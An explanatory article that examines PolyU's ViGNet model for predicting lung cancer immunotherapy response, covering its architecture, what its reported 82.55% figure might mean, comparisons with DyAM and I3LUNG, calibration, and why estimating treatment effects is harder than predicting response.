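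On a real slide, the differences between scores must be much larger for one patch to get a large share of the weight. If one patch scores 2 and 9,999 others score 0, the first gets less than 0.1% of the total weight. It would have to score about 9.2 to get half. The network can learn such differences, but with few patients it may learn them from chance features of a few slides.

Attention pooling has held up well against newer methods. *Modeling Whole-Slide Images as Dynamic Tumor Microenvironment Fields* (2026) compared several ways of estimating gene activity from slides. For EGFR, a gene that often drives lung cancer, attention pooling reached an AUC of 0.726 and the paper's new method 0.740. For FOXP3, a gene active in cells that restrain the immune response, attention pooling reached 0.777 and the new method 0.810. Each result varied by roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the advantage for EGFR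 is too small to mean much. TransMIL, another newer design, reached only 0.670 for EGFR.

Developers often display the weights as a heat map over the slide, which can help a pathologist check the model. The thymus study also used a second program to identify the cell nuclei in the high-attention regions. A high weight shows that a patch contributed a lot to the summary, but it does not show whether the patch raised or lowered the predicted chance of response, or whether its tissue has any biological effect on the drug.

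The basic method also ignores the position of each patch. Shuffling the patches would leave z unchanged, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If each patch is small, a tumour with T cells spread throughout and one with the same number of T cells along its border could have similar summaries. Wider patches help, which is another reason to use several scales.

Other designs let patches influence one another before pooling. The survival model in *Graph attention-based fusion of pathology images and gene expression* links patches in a graph and mixes information between adjacent ones. *Predicting Targeted Therapy Resistance in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in which any patch can affect any other. This captures relations across the whole slide, but 4,600 patches form about 21 million ordered pairs, and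 the network has to learn which of them matter. The words "Global Relation" in ViGNet's full name suggest that it may do something similar, but PolyU does not explain the name.

### The gene-driven encoder

A gene expression profile can contain values for about 20,000 genes, while a study of immunotherapy response may have only a few hundred patients. Some genes will therefore match the outcomes by chance, and a flexible network can fit these coincidences. The encoder's main purpose is to reduce the profile to a short embedding that keeps the information relevant to predicting response.

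Developers usually first put the values on a logarithmic scale, because one gene can be thousands of times as active as another. Many then reduce the number of inputs by selecting only some genes or combining them into signatures, which are groups of genes that reflect one process or type of cell. Connecting 20,000 genes to a layer of 256 units takes 5.12 million adjustable weights, whereas connecting 30 signatures takes 7,680. However, a fixed signature can leave out a gene whose importance its designers didn't recognize.

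The network can be fairly simple. *Advancing Cancer Prognosis with Hierarchical Fusion of Genomic, Proteomic and Pathology Imaging* includes a self-normalising network among its comparison models. This network predicts survival from gene and protein profiles, using a mathematical function that keeps values in a stable range as they pass from layer to layer so that training does not break down.

PolyU's term "gene-driven" could describe two designs. The encoder may take genes as its input and produce an embedding, or it may use the gene profile to select relevant parts of the image. The second design would be more ambitious, and researchers have already built models that do this with cross-attention.

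The value of collecting a gene profile depends on how much of the same information is already visible on the slide. Patkar, Chen and colleagues trained a model called HistoTME to estimate 30 gene signatures from NSCLC slides alone (*Predicting the Tumor Microenvironment Composition and Immunotherapy Response*). Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with the measured values, so a straight-line prediction from the slide would account for about a quarter (0.5²) of the variation in a typical signature. Some of the remaining variation is measurement noise, but a measured profile probably still adds information.

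Measuring gene expression is a practical drawback because it takes money, time and tissue, and a small biopsy may have little left after the routine tests. *VGAT* is meant to avoid this problem by reconstructing genomic information for its survival predictions. PolyU does not say in its announcement whether ViGNet can work without a gene profile or how much accuracy it would lose, which a hospital that does not routinely profile its lung cancers would need to know.

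### The cancer-type text

ViGNet also takes as input what PolyU calls "cancer-type text", which could be as short as "lung adenocarcinoma". A text encoder, usually part of a language model, turns the words into an embedding that the network can combine with its other embeddings.

The network can use the type of cancer to interpret the rest of the data. Adenocarcinomas tend to form glands, while squamous cell carcinomas often produce keratin, the protein in hair and nails, so a slide feature that is ordinary in one may be unusual in the other.

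Even so, the text holds very little information. If it only separates two types, a single yes-or-no value could replace it, and the network could often identify the type from the slide alone. Text is more useful when the encoder already links words to images. CONCH's developers trained it on pairs of pathology images and written descriptions, so a picture of a tumour and a sentence describing it receive similar embeddings. In a model built on such an encoder, the name of a cancer can indicate the visual features that usually go with it.

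The network can also use the text as a shortcut. If patients with one cancer type responded more often in the training data, the network can gain accuracy by rating everyone with that type as more likely to respond. This is a legitimate inference, but it does not help a doctor judge which of two patients with adenocarcinoma is more likely to respond.

### Fusion and cross-attention

The simplest way to combine data is late fusion, in which one model makes a prediction from the slide, another makes one from the genes, and the software averages them. This works even if the two models have nothing in common, but the slide then has the same influence whatever the genes show. This is a problem because T cells inside a tumour may be a good sign if their genes indicate that they are active, but a much weaker one if the genes indicate exhaustion, a state in which T cells largely stop attacking.

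Joining the embeddings before the final prediction allows the network to learn such combinations. The lung cancer model in *Predicting Targeted Therapy Resistance in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* reduces each patient's slides to 32 numbers, which a fusion layer combines with the patient's other data. This short embedding also prevents the slides from overwhelming smaller inputs. But the model compresses the slides before fusion, so if the image network averages away a small cluster of T cells, gene measurements cannot recover it.

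Cross-attention lets the genes influence which patches the network keeps. The software computes a list of numbers called a query, q, from a gene or group of genes. From each patch j it computes two more lists, a key, k_j, and a value, v_j. A query and a key that match well have a large product, which gives the patch a large weight:

a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

output = Σ_j a_j v_j

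Here d is the length of the query, and dividing by √d keeps long lists from producing extreme scores. The formula is similar to that of attention pooling, but cross-attention gives each patch a separate score for every gene group instead of a single score.

In an invented example, one patch contains T cells, another contains dividing tumour cells and the last contains scar tissue. A query from T-cell genes gives them scores of 2, 0 and 0 after the division by √d. The weights are then about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the output mostly describes the patch with T cells. A query from cell-division genes might score the patches 0, 2 and 0, and its output would then mostly describe the dividing cells. The network therefore produces a separate summary of the tissue for each biological process.

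The multimodal co-attention transformer, a well-known survival model, uses this approach. Its developers grouped genes by function, such as suppressing or driving tumours, and used each group to weight the patches. *Tissue Classification and Whole-Slide Images Analysis via Modeling of the Tumor Microenvironment* (2026), a later effort to combine tissue appearance with gene activity, cites the model. The graph-based survival model also uses attention to relate patches to gene signatures, but it first mixes each patch with its neighbours, so the signatures act on small neighbourhoods of tissue.

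A standard gene profile does not record location, so the network has to use cross-attention to infer from patterns across patients which genes were active in which patch. A heat map showing "T-cell genes" over one corner of a tumour is therefore a guess about location, which a pathologist could check by staining the tissue for T cells. Newer laboratory methods measure gene activity at known positions on a slide, which gives a model trained on such data much better evidence for linking genes to patches.

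Cross-attention gains its extra flexibility by adding many adjustable weights, but in a small study these can fit chance patterns as easily as real ones. A fair test would compare cross-attention with simply joining the embeddings, using the same patients and encoders.

Other researchers had already combined ViGNet's two main data types for the same purpose. JNCCN 360's *Multicenter RNA and Pathology Analysis Predicts Immunotherapy Outcomes in NSCLC* (2025), a news report for cancer specialists, describes the Lung Cancer Immunotherapy Response Assessment (LIRA) model. Zhaojun Wang of Nanfang Hospital in Guangdong and colleagues developed it to predict the outcome of checkpoint inhibitor treatment from gene expression and tissue features. If ViGNet is new, it must be mainly because of its multi-scale images, its use of text or how it relates the inputs.

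### Training and the final answer

The last part of such a network is usually small. It takes the combined embedding and calculates a single score, s, which a standard formula converts into a probability of response:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 1 gives about 73%. The developer then chooses a cut-off, and the software labels patients above it as likely responders.

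Training compares these probabilities with what happened to past patients. A common penalty is −ln(p) for a patient who responded and −ln(1 − p) for one who did not. If p, the predicted probability of response, is 73%, the penalty is 0.31 if the patient responded and 1.31 if not. The penalty is largest when the network gives a high probability to the wrong outcome. After each small group of patients, the training software adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the penalty, repeating this over the whole training set many times.

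The network can only learn the definition of response that its developers give it. The HEX study tested its model on 148 patients with advanced NSCLC who had received checkpoint inhibitors at Stanford. It counted complete and partial responses as success, and stable or progressing disease as failure. Under this common rule, a patient whose tumour stops growing for two years gets the same label as one whose tumour grows within weeks. Some of the Stanford patients had chemotherapy alongside the checkpoint inhibitors, so their labels reflect both treatments. PolyU's announcement does not define response for ViGNet, and a doctor would need that definition to interpret a positive prediction.

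Few hospitals have enough immunotherapy patients to train every part of such a network from scratch, so developers start with parts already trained on other data. *Predicting Targeted Therapy Resistance in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* describes a patch encoder trained on images of lung adenocarcinoma and a transformer that combines the patches. The transformer started from weights trained on five types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour data. The researchers then adjusted the transformer to their own patients and to the task of predicting resistance. They needed their small dataset only for this last step because the network had already learned general features of tissue from thousands of other slides.

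Developers also have to keep some patients out of training. The thymus study used 50% of its public dataset to train the model, 30% for validation and 20% for testing. The team uses validation patients to choose settings and decide when to stop training, so the final test needs patients who played no part in those choices. Test patients also have to be kept out of preparatory steps. If a team picks genes by looking at the outcomes of all patients, information about the test group's outcomes leaks into the model.

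### No CT scans and no follow-up data

PolyU says ViGNet uses tissue images and "clinical data, including gene expression profiles and cancer-type text". The clinical data may include other types, but PolyU does not mention CT scans or repeated measurements. This is a notable gap between ViGNet and the platform, which PolyU says uses medical images and follows changes over time.

A biopsy needle samples a tiny part of one tumour, while a CT scan shows all the visible tumours in the chest. *Evolving non-invasive biomarkers in NSCLC immunotherapy* gives this as a reason to use radiomics, in which software measures the texture, shape and brightness of tumours on a scan. These features can reflect how densely the cells are packed or how well blood reaches them. The review also cites a meta-analysis in which patients with low-risk CT textures lived longer, and went longer without progression,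 than high-risk patients. These textures may partly indicate who has milder disease, regardless of treatment.

Other groups have combined CT with tissue, including the developers of DyAM, which AuntMinnie reported on. *A radio-pathological fusion model for predicting PD-L1 expression and immunotherapy response* describes a model that estimates PD-L1 status from CT scans and ordinary slides. Its developers divided 328 patients into training, validation and test sets. The combined model scored higher than either type of image alone, but its AUC fell from 0.90 in training to 0.80 in validation and 0.73 in testing. A drop like this usually means that the model fits its training patients too closely, a risk that grows with every added input. Still, in a separate group of immunotherapy patients, those with high scores lived longer and went longer without progression.

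Chan also co-authored *Pretreatment radiomic biomarker for immunotherapy responder prediction in stage IB-IV NSCLC* with Wu, Zhan and others. The study used CT scans from several hospitals to examine response to checkpoint inhibitors. PolyU does not say whether the platform uses that work or whether the team plans to add CT to ViGNet.

The lack of repeated measurements matters more for the digital twin. ViGNet's named inputs are as static as those PolyU criticises in other tools. Without a new biopsy, the prediction stays the same even if the tumour has visibly shrunk. Delta-radiomics does capture such changes, by comparing a tumour's features between a first scan and an early follow-up. However, the follow-up scan takes place after treatment has begun, so it cannot inform the first choice of drug.

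A platform could still use ViGNet's result as a starting estimate and update it with Bayes' rule. In an invented example, ViGNet gives a patient a 40% chance of responding. The first follow-up scan shows slight shrinkage, which doctors see at that stage in 60% of eventual responders and 10% of non-responders. The updated chance is 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.06), or 80%. This calculation works only if about 40 in every 100 patients given a 40% chance do respond. A model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate probabilities, so its developers would have to check the probabilities separately before a platform could use them this way.

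## How accurate ViGNet is and what 82.55% means

PolyU reports a "discrimination performance" of 82.55% for ViGNet but does not name the measure. It also says that the model predicted response to immunotherapy better than "baseline approaches", which it does not identify.

The 82.55% figure is probably an AUC of 0.8255. PolyU writes of "discrimination", the statistical term for a model's ability to separate two groups, here responders and non-responders, and the AUC is the usual measure of it. But PolyU also writes of "response classification", which many developers measure by accuracy. The figure could instead be that quite different measure, the percentage of patients whom the model labels correctly.

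PolyU's announcement also leaves these points open:

- how many patients the team studied, and which hospitals or public collections supplied their data
- whether "response" means tumour shrinkage that doctors observed after treatment or an estimate from other data
- how the team separated training patients from test patients
- how the baseline approaches scored
- how much accuracy ViGNet loses without each of its inputs
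- whether anyone has tested it at hospitals that supplied no training data

The paper in *Medical Image Analysis* is the place to check them, and each could change how much the 82.55% is worth.

### AUC and accuracy

Suppose a model scores seven patients. The three responders get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four non-responders get 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each responder with each non-responder gives 12 pairs, and the responder has the higher score in nine of them. The AUC is therefore 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75.

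This calculation needs no cut-off. Accuracy does, because the software has to label each patient before anyone can count the correct labels. Three different cut-offs give these results for the same seven patients:

| Cut-off | Responders found | Non-responders wrongly flagged | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| 0.55 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 5 of 7 |

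Accuracy is 71% each time, although the strictest cut-off misses two responders and the most lenient misses none. The AUC, or "area under the curve", summarises performance across all the cut-offs. The curve plots the share of responders found against the share of non-responders wrongly flagged, as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient.

Accuracy also depends on how common responders are. If 30% of patients respond, software that labels everyone a non-responder is 70% accurate without looking at any data, while its AUC is 0.5. An accuracy of 82.55% would be only about 13 points higher. Among 1,000 such patients, a model could reach roughly this accuracy by finding 150 of the 300 responders and correctly ruling out 675 of the 700 non-responders, or by finding 255 responders and ruling out 570 non-responders. The first model would miss 150 people whom the drug would have helped, and the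 second would miss 45.

One model can have a higher AUC than another but lower accuracy. *A radio-pathological fusion model for predicting PD-L1 expression and immunotherapy response* compares a model that uses slides alone with one that also uses CT scans. On the test patients, adding CT raised the AUC for predicting PD-L1 status from 0.70 to 0.73 but lowered accuracy from 72% to 66%. At its chosen cut-off, the combined model found more of the PD-L1-positive tumours than the slide-only model (83% against 71%) but correctly ruled out fewer of the negative ones (44% against 71%).

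### What the figure would mean for 1,000 patients

Doctors usually want to know a test's sensitivity, the share of responders it finds, and its specificity, the share of non-responders it correctly rules out. An AUC does not determine either number, but it gives a rough idea of what is achievable. If the scores of responders and non-responders follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.8255 has a cut-off at which sensitivity and specificity are both about 75%.

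At that cut-off, a group of 1,000 patients of whom 300 respond would divide as follows:

| | Respond | Do not respond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as likely responders | 225 | 175 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 525 | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 400 flagged patients, 225 (56%) respond, compared with 75 (12.5%) of the 600 others. This is useful because every patient had a 30% chance of responding before the test. But the result is much less certain than "82.55%" may sound to a patient. Nearly half of those flagged would not respond, and a hospital that gave the drug only to flagged patients would miss a quarter of the people it would have helped.

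A more lenient cut-off would miss fewer responders. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the model could find 270 of the 300 responders, but it would also flag about 330 non-responders, so only 45% of the flagged group would respond. The best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which varies with the patient's other options.

The 56% would change at a hospital with a different response rate, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed at 75%. With 200 responders among 1,000 patients, the model would flag 350 people, of whom 150 (43%) would respond. With 450 responders, about 71% of those flagged would respond. That is roughly the response rate implied by Haslam and colleagues' estimates for NSCLC with high PD-L1. A doctor therefore cannot use the percentage from a study of very different patients to interpret a positive result.

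### Observed and inferred responses

The most direct way to label patients for training is to treat them and measure their tumours afterwards. The developers of HEX did this with their 148 Stanford patients. *Pretreatment radiomic biomarker for immunotherapy responder*, the CT study that Chan co-authored, also used data from treated patients, 319 people who received immunotherapy between January 2015 and November 2021. PolyU does not say whether any of them are in ViGNet's dataset.

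Such data are scarce, especially when the model also needs a slide and a gene expression profile for every patient. The Cancer Genome Atlas has both for many lung cancers, but most of its patients were treated before checkpoint inhibitors became standard, so nobody knows whether they would have responded to these drugs.

Some researchers fill the gap with a calculated score. A widely used tool called Tumor Immune Dysfunction and Exclusion (TIDE) estimates from gene activity how well a tumour evades the immune system, and uses that estimate to predict response to immunotherapy. The breast cancer study *Integrative bioinformatics and experimental validation unveil CRISP3* used TIDE to assess whether its gene-based model could predict response.

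TIDE calculates its labels from gene expression, so testing a model that also takes gene expression as an input against those labels is circular. The model can score well by learning to reproduce TIDE's formula, whether or not the formula is right about patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that TIDE's labels are correct for 65% of patients and a new model matches those labels 82.55% of the time. If the model's mismatches with TIDE are unrelated to TIDE's own errors, the model predicts patients' real outcomes correctly only about 60% of the time.

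Nothing in PolyU's announcement indicates that ViGNet's team used TIDE or any other inferred label. But PolyU also does not say that all the patients in the study received immunotherapy, which is the first thing to check in the paper. An AUC of 0.83 would be a good result if it was measured against observed responses, but it would be little evidence about treatment if it was measured against TIDE labels, since those are inferred.

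### Test patients, baselines and ablations

When developers randomly split a dataset into training and test sets, they have to put all of a patient's slides in the same set, because otherwise the model may recognise a tumour from the training set during testing.

Even a proper division can go wrong later. The team behind the CT-and-slide model of PD-L1 status tried five types of classifier on the CT features and kept the one that did best on the test set. The test patients thus helped to choose the model that they were supposed to judge, which tends to inflate the result. (The CT model still reached an AUC of only 0.63.)

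The number of test patients also affects how precise the AUC is. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.8255 from 100 patients, 30 of them responders, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.73 to 0.92. With 1,000 patients and 300 responders, the interval narrows to about 0.79 to 0.86, which is still too wide for the second decimal in "82.55%" to mean much.

PolyU's claim that ViGNet beat its baselines is hard to interpret without knowing what the baselines were. In medical imaging papers, they are often other neural networks trained on the same data. Beating those would show that ViGNet's design is a technical improvement. Hospitals would be more interested in whether ViGNet beats the PD-L1 test they already run, or a simple formula based on age, general health and blood results. A comparison with LIRA would also be informative because LIRA uses gene expression and tissue features too,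 so the models would differ mainly in how they process them.

An ablation is a related test in which developers remove one part of a model, retrain it and measure how much worse it performs. For ViGNet, the most useful ablations would remove the gene expression profile, the slide, the cancer-type text and the extra magnifications, one at a time. If the model did nearly as well without gene expression, hospitals could save the cost of measuring it.

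Small test sets often cannot settle such questions. The CT-and-slide team's combined model was clearly better than the single-input versions on the 219 training patients. On the 53 test patients it still had the highest AUC, but it beat the slides-only model by only 0.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Testing at other hospitals

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. It reveals problems that are missed when the data are randomly divided into training and test sets. If every slide comes from the same laboratory, the training and test slides have the same dyes and scanner, so a model that mistakenly relies on them will still do well on the test. The patients are also treated under the same hospital practices, such as how early doctors order scans and which patients they consider fit for immunotherapy.

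The developers have to freeze the model and its cut-off before testing them at the new hospital. If they adjust the cut-off after seeing the results, the sensitivity and specificity will look better than a doctor there could have achieved at the time. The CT-and-slide study had this weakness when it moved from PD-L1 status to survival. It tested the model on 47 immunotherapy patients, of whom 17 were lost to follow-up for overall survival, and used software to choose a cut-off from those same patients' outcomes. This tends to exaggerate the gap between the high-score and low-score groups.

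PolyU says the ViGNet research "supports the practical deployment of AI methods in clinical settings". Success at several outside hospitals would be good evidence for that claim, while a high score on patients from one source would show that the approach is worth testing further.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. A digital twin needs calibrated probabilities before it can update them with Bayes' rule. The AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a programming error halved every probability, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but a patient with a 40% chance would be told 20%.

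That difference can change a decision. A patient with an autoimmune disease, who faces a higher risk from immunotherapy, might accept the drug at a 40% chance of response but refuse it at 20%. Knowing that she ranks above most other patients would not help her decide, because even a high-ranking patient may have a poor chance if few patients in the group respond.

To check calibration, developers group test patients by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with the share who responded. If the predictions for 80 patients average 60%, about 48 of them should respond. If only 32 do, the model overestimates the chance of response for patients like these. A calibration curve plots these comparisons.

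Checking calibration takes more patients than many studies have. If 20 people each have a 60% chance of responding, anywhere from 8 to 16 responders would be unsurprising. Results from a group this small cannot show whether a model is well calibrated or wrong by 15 percentage points.

A model can also lose its calibration when it moves to a new hospital. Suppose that half the patients responded where the developers trained it, but only a quarter respond at the new hospital. If responders and non-responders otherwise look the same in both places, a simple correction works:

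new odds = old odds × (new hospital's odds ÷ old hospital's odds)

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A patient with a predicted chance of 60% has odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The average odds of response are 1 at the old hospital and 1/3 at the new one, so the patient's corrected odds are 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5, which is a chance of 33%. The correction lowers every patient's predicted chance but keeps their ranking the same, so the AUC at the new hospital does not change.

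PolyU gives no calibration result for ViGNet, and a digital twin that showed doctors its probabilities would need one.

### How other predictors perform

ViGNet can be compared with DyAM, the earlier model that combines CT scans, PD-L1 slides and genetic data. Researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York published it in 2022 in *Multimodal integration of radiology, pathology and genomics for prediction of response*. They used data collected during diagnosis from 247 of the hospital's patients with advanced NSCLC and known treatment outcomes. DyAM's AUC was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.86, while the interval for the PD-L1 score was 0.65 to 0.81. If ViGNet's 82.55% is an AUC, it falls well inside DyAM's interval, so it is not evidence of progress since 2022.

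The largest recent study is I3LUNG, a project whose first results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in September 2026. According to UChicago Medicine's *AI tool successfully predicts outcomes of immunotherapy in lung cancer* (2026), the project used the records of 2,396 patients with advanced NSCLC from six centres in Europe, Israel and the United States. A model using clinical data and blood results reached an AUC of 0.77, and a version that also used scans and digital pathology reached 0.88. The project's models consistently did better than the standard biomarkers.

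I3LUNG also tested whether doctors make better predictions with the tool. Ten lung cancer specialists and ten doctors from other fields judged 100 real cases, first without the AI and then with it. Their AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.87, they agreed with one another more often, and the non-specialists improved most. Part of the gain could come from seeing each case a second time. The doctors' AUC with the AI was also very close to the best model's 0.88, so they may largely have adopted its answers. If so, their review would give patients little protection when the model is wrong.

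Other models need less data, such as Path-IO, which works from routine pathology slides. The ASCO Post's *Metastatic NSCLC deep learning pathomics platform may help predict response to immunotherapy* reports that the developers tested Path-IO on patient groups from several countries and on a phase III randomised trial. This is a broader test than a single hospital can offer, although they applied the model to past patients. Dr Bandyopadhyay, one of the researchers, says hospitals could add Path-IO to their existing work without significant expense if further studies validate it.

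ESMO Daily Reporter's *Study supports radiomics in predicting immunotherapy effectiveness in advanced NSCLC* describes a study of 375 patients at one centre. Models that combined CT features with health records predicted survival better than PD-L1 did. The researchers tried 36 combinations of three sets of inputs, four types of classifier and three outcomes. With that many, some will look good by chance, so the best ones need to be tested again at another centre.

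| Model | Inputs | Patients | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGNet | Slides, gene expression, cancer type | Not in PolyU's announcement | Response | 82.55%, probably AUC |
| DyAM | CT, PD-L1 slides, genetic data | 247 at one centre | Response | AUC 0.80 |
| I3LUNG, basic version | Clinical data, blood tests | 2,396 at six centres in the whole study | Response and survival | AUC 0.77 |
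| I3LUNG, fuller version | The same plus scans and slides | As above | Response and survival | AUC 0.88 |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the models, because the models predict different things, and survival depends on later treatments and other illnesses as well as on the tumour's response. Some patients had a checkpoint inhibitor alone, while others also had chemotherapy. DyAM's figure comes from cross-validation, which is usually an easier test than predicting results for patients from other hospitals.

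The mix of patients can change an AUC even when the model and the outcome stay the same. For example, suppose 40% of fit patients respond to a treatment but only 10% of frail ones do. A model that scores patients only on whether they are fit or frail would have an AUC of 0.70 in a study with 100 of each. In a study of only fit patients, it would give everyone the same score, so its AUC would be 0.50. Clinical trials often exclude frail patients, so a model with a lower AUC in a trial may be better than one with a higher AUC in routine care.

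Performance also varies by tumour type. *AI biomarkers show promise for predicting cancer immunotherapy response* (2026) reports on a review that found such tools promising but uneven across cancers. Finding out whether ViGNet is better than DyAM or I3LUNG would require testing all three on the same patients against the same outcome.

### Whether more data are worth collecting

Combining data makes biological sense because slides, gene profiles and scans each cover something the others miss, and the results so far mostly support doing so. A 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, summarised by France's Institut national du cancer, tried several ways of combining slides, gene expression and clinical information for NSCLC patients. Most of the combined models beat both the best single-input model and PD-L1. ESMO's *A multimodal AI model shows promise in predicting survival* reports that adding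 PET scans to clinical data can improve predictions of how long patients on immunotherapy go without progression.

In the *Nature Communications* study, most of the combinations sorted patients by risk better than PD-L1 did, but only "several" did better than routine clinical features alone. These ordinary facts about a patient's health may be a harder baseline to beat than PD-L1, which is a fairly easy one.

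Blood tests are the strongest candidates for a cheap alternative. Nearly every cancer patient has them before treatment, and they can reveal inflammation, poor nutrition or failing organs, all of which are linked to worse outcomes. Hospitals can repeat them every few weeks, unlike biopsies. I3LUNG's basic version shows how useful such data can be. Marina Garassino, the study's senior author, says that tools built "even from routinely available clinical data" can outperform current biomarkers. Some of this success may come from identifying patients who are well enough to live longer on any treatment, rather than those who benefit from immunotherapy in particular.

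I3LUNG's figures also give an idea of how much the extra data could help. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.77 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 70%, and an AUC of 0.88 to about 80%. In the group of 1,000 patients with 300 responders, the version with the extra data would find 240 responders instead of 210 and wrongly flag 140 people instead of 210. That is a substantial gain if both versions were tested on the same kind of patients, but UChicago Medicine does not say whether they were.

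Lung cancer diagnosis normally includes scans and tissue slides, so the main extra costs of I3LUNG's fuller version are digitising the slides and running the software. ViGNet also needs a gene expression profile, which many hospitals do not measure routinely. To justify the cost of that profile, ViGNet would have to do clearly better than a model that uses the same patients' slides, scans and blood results.

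## Why comparing treatments is harder than predicting response

PolyU says its system can "simulate the effectiveness of different treatment options". For a patient with lung cancer, the software would have to estimate that patient's outcome with immunotherapy, chemotherapy and any other treatment the doctor is considering. The patient will receive only one of these next, so nobody can see how the others would have turned out. ViGNet avoids this problem because it covers a single class of drug, and its developers can check its predictions against what happened to patients who took drugs in that class.

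### The treatment effect

Statisticians write the quantity a doctor needs as:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

Y is the outcome, for example 1 if the tumour responds and 0 if it does not. Y(1) is the outcome the patient would have with immunotherapy, and Y(0) is the outcome the same patient would have with chemotherapy. X is what the doctor knows about the patient before treatment, such as age, PD-L1 level and gene profile. E means the average, and the vertical bar limits that average to patients with the characteristics in X. The whole expression is the treatment effect, which is the average difference in outcome between immunotherapy and chemotherapy for patients who resemble this one.

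The difference Y(1) − Y(0) cannot be measured for any one person, because one of the two outcomes is always missing. The average difference is easier to estimate, because some patients can provide Y(1) and similar patients can provide Y(0).

Two invented patients show why the difference matters more than the response rate.

| | Response with immunotherapy | Response with chemotherapy | Treatment effect |
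|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Patient B | 30% | 5% | 25 points |

If a model that predicts response to immunotherapy ranks A above B, the ranking is correct, but B benefits more from getting immunotherapy instead of chemotherapy. Making that switch for 100 patients like A produces 5 extra responses, compared with 25 for 100 patients like B. A third patient might have a 60% chance of responding to immunotherapy and a 70% chance of responding to chemotherapy. The model would rank this patient level with A, although immunotherapy would be the worse choice.

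A more accurate response model would not help, because the model already ranks A and B correctly. Oncologists make a related distinction between prognostic markers, such as good general health, which identify patients who tend to do well on any treatment, and predictive markers, which identify those who gain more from one treatment than from another. Developers who train a model only on patients who received immunotherapy cannot tell which kind of marker it has found, because they have no patients on a different treatment for comparison.

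The treatment effect also depends on which outcome Y measures. The PARTNER trial tested olaparib, a drug that interferes with DNA repair, in women having chemotherapy before breast cancer surgery. In *The PARTNER trial of neoadjuvant olaparib with chemotherapy in triple-negative breast cancer*, Abraham, Hickish and colleagues report on 559 patients without inherited mutations in BRCA1 or BRCA2, genes that help to repair DNA. No invasive cancer remained at surgery in 51% of those who received olaparib and 52% of those who had chemotherapy alone. After three years, 80% of the olaparib group and 79% of the chemotherapy-only group were alive without a relapse or similar setback. For these patients, the average effect of olaparib was close to zero on both measures.

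Results were different for patients who had inherited a BRCA mutation. In *Neoadjuvant PARP inhibitor scheduling in BRCA1 and BRCA2 related breast cancer* (2025), the cancer disappeared in 25 of 39 patients given olaparib (64.1%) and in 30 of 43 given chemotherapy alone (69.8%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But after three years, an estimated 96.4% of the olaparib group were free of setbacks, against 80.1% of the chemotherapy group. The groups are small, and the survival result only just reaches statistical significance. Even so, software would recommend olaparib to these women if it were trained on survival, but not if it were trained on tumour response.

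### Confounding by indication

Comparing treatments directly from hospital records can be misleading, because doctors choose treatments for reasons that also affect the outcome. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. For example, doctors might mostly give chemotherapy to fit patients, because frail ones tolerate it badly, and immunotherapy to frail patients.

| | Responses with immunotherapy | Responses with chemotherapy |
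|---|---|---|
| Fit patients | 10 of 20 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Frail patients | 16 of 80 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Everyone | 26 of 100 (26%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

Immunotherapy is 10 points better for both fit and frail patients, but it looks 8 points worse when the two groups are combined. A model trained on these records without accounting for fitness would recommend the wrong drug to every patient.

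A randomised trial removes the problem by assigning treatments by chance. If each group had 50 fit and 50 frail patients, 35% would respond to immunotherapy and 25% to chemotherapy, which is the correct comparison. Random assignment also tends to balance characteristics that nobody measured or thought of, and we can't rely on any analysis of ordinary records to do that.

Randomised trials are usually large enough to estimate the average effect of a treatment but too small to estimate its effect in narrow groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain in patients like A, a trial would need about 1,500 of them on each treatment. To detect the 25-point gain in patients like B, it would need about 32 on each. Trials can therefore identify patients who benefit greatly much more easily than they can rule out small benefits for the rest.

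Without a trial, researchers have to correct for the doctors' choices. They can compare only equally fit patients, or use a propensity score, the chance that a patient with given characteristics receives a particular treatment. In the example, a fit patient has a 20% chance of immunotherapy and a frail one 80%. Researchers weight each patient by one divided by the chance of receiving the treatment that patient had. The 20 fit patients on immunotherapy count five times each and the 80 frail ones 1.25 times each, so the fit and the frail each count as 100 people. The weighted response rates are 35% for immunotherapy and 25% for chemotherapy, as in the trial.

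The correction worked because only fitness influenced the choice, and the records included it. In a real hospital, a doctor may avoid chemotherapy because a patient looked unwell in the consulting room, and no database field records that impression. The PolyU platform's wide range of records could help here, since clinical notes sometimes explain a decision that coded data leave out. Researchers studying localised prostate and lung cancer extracted such factors from notes, and their estimates appeared less biased when compared with randomised trials.

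Researchers also need data on each kind of patient under each treatment. Doctors seldom give pembrolizumab alone to NSCLC patients with low PD-L1, so the records include few such cases. Software will still produce a number for these patients by extrapolating from others, and readers can't tell from the number alone that it is a guess.

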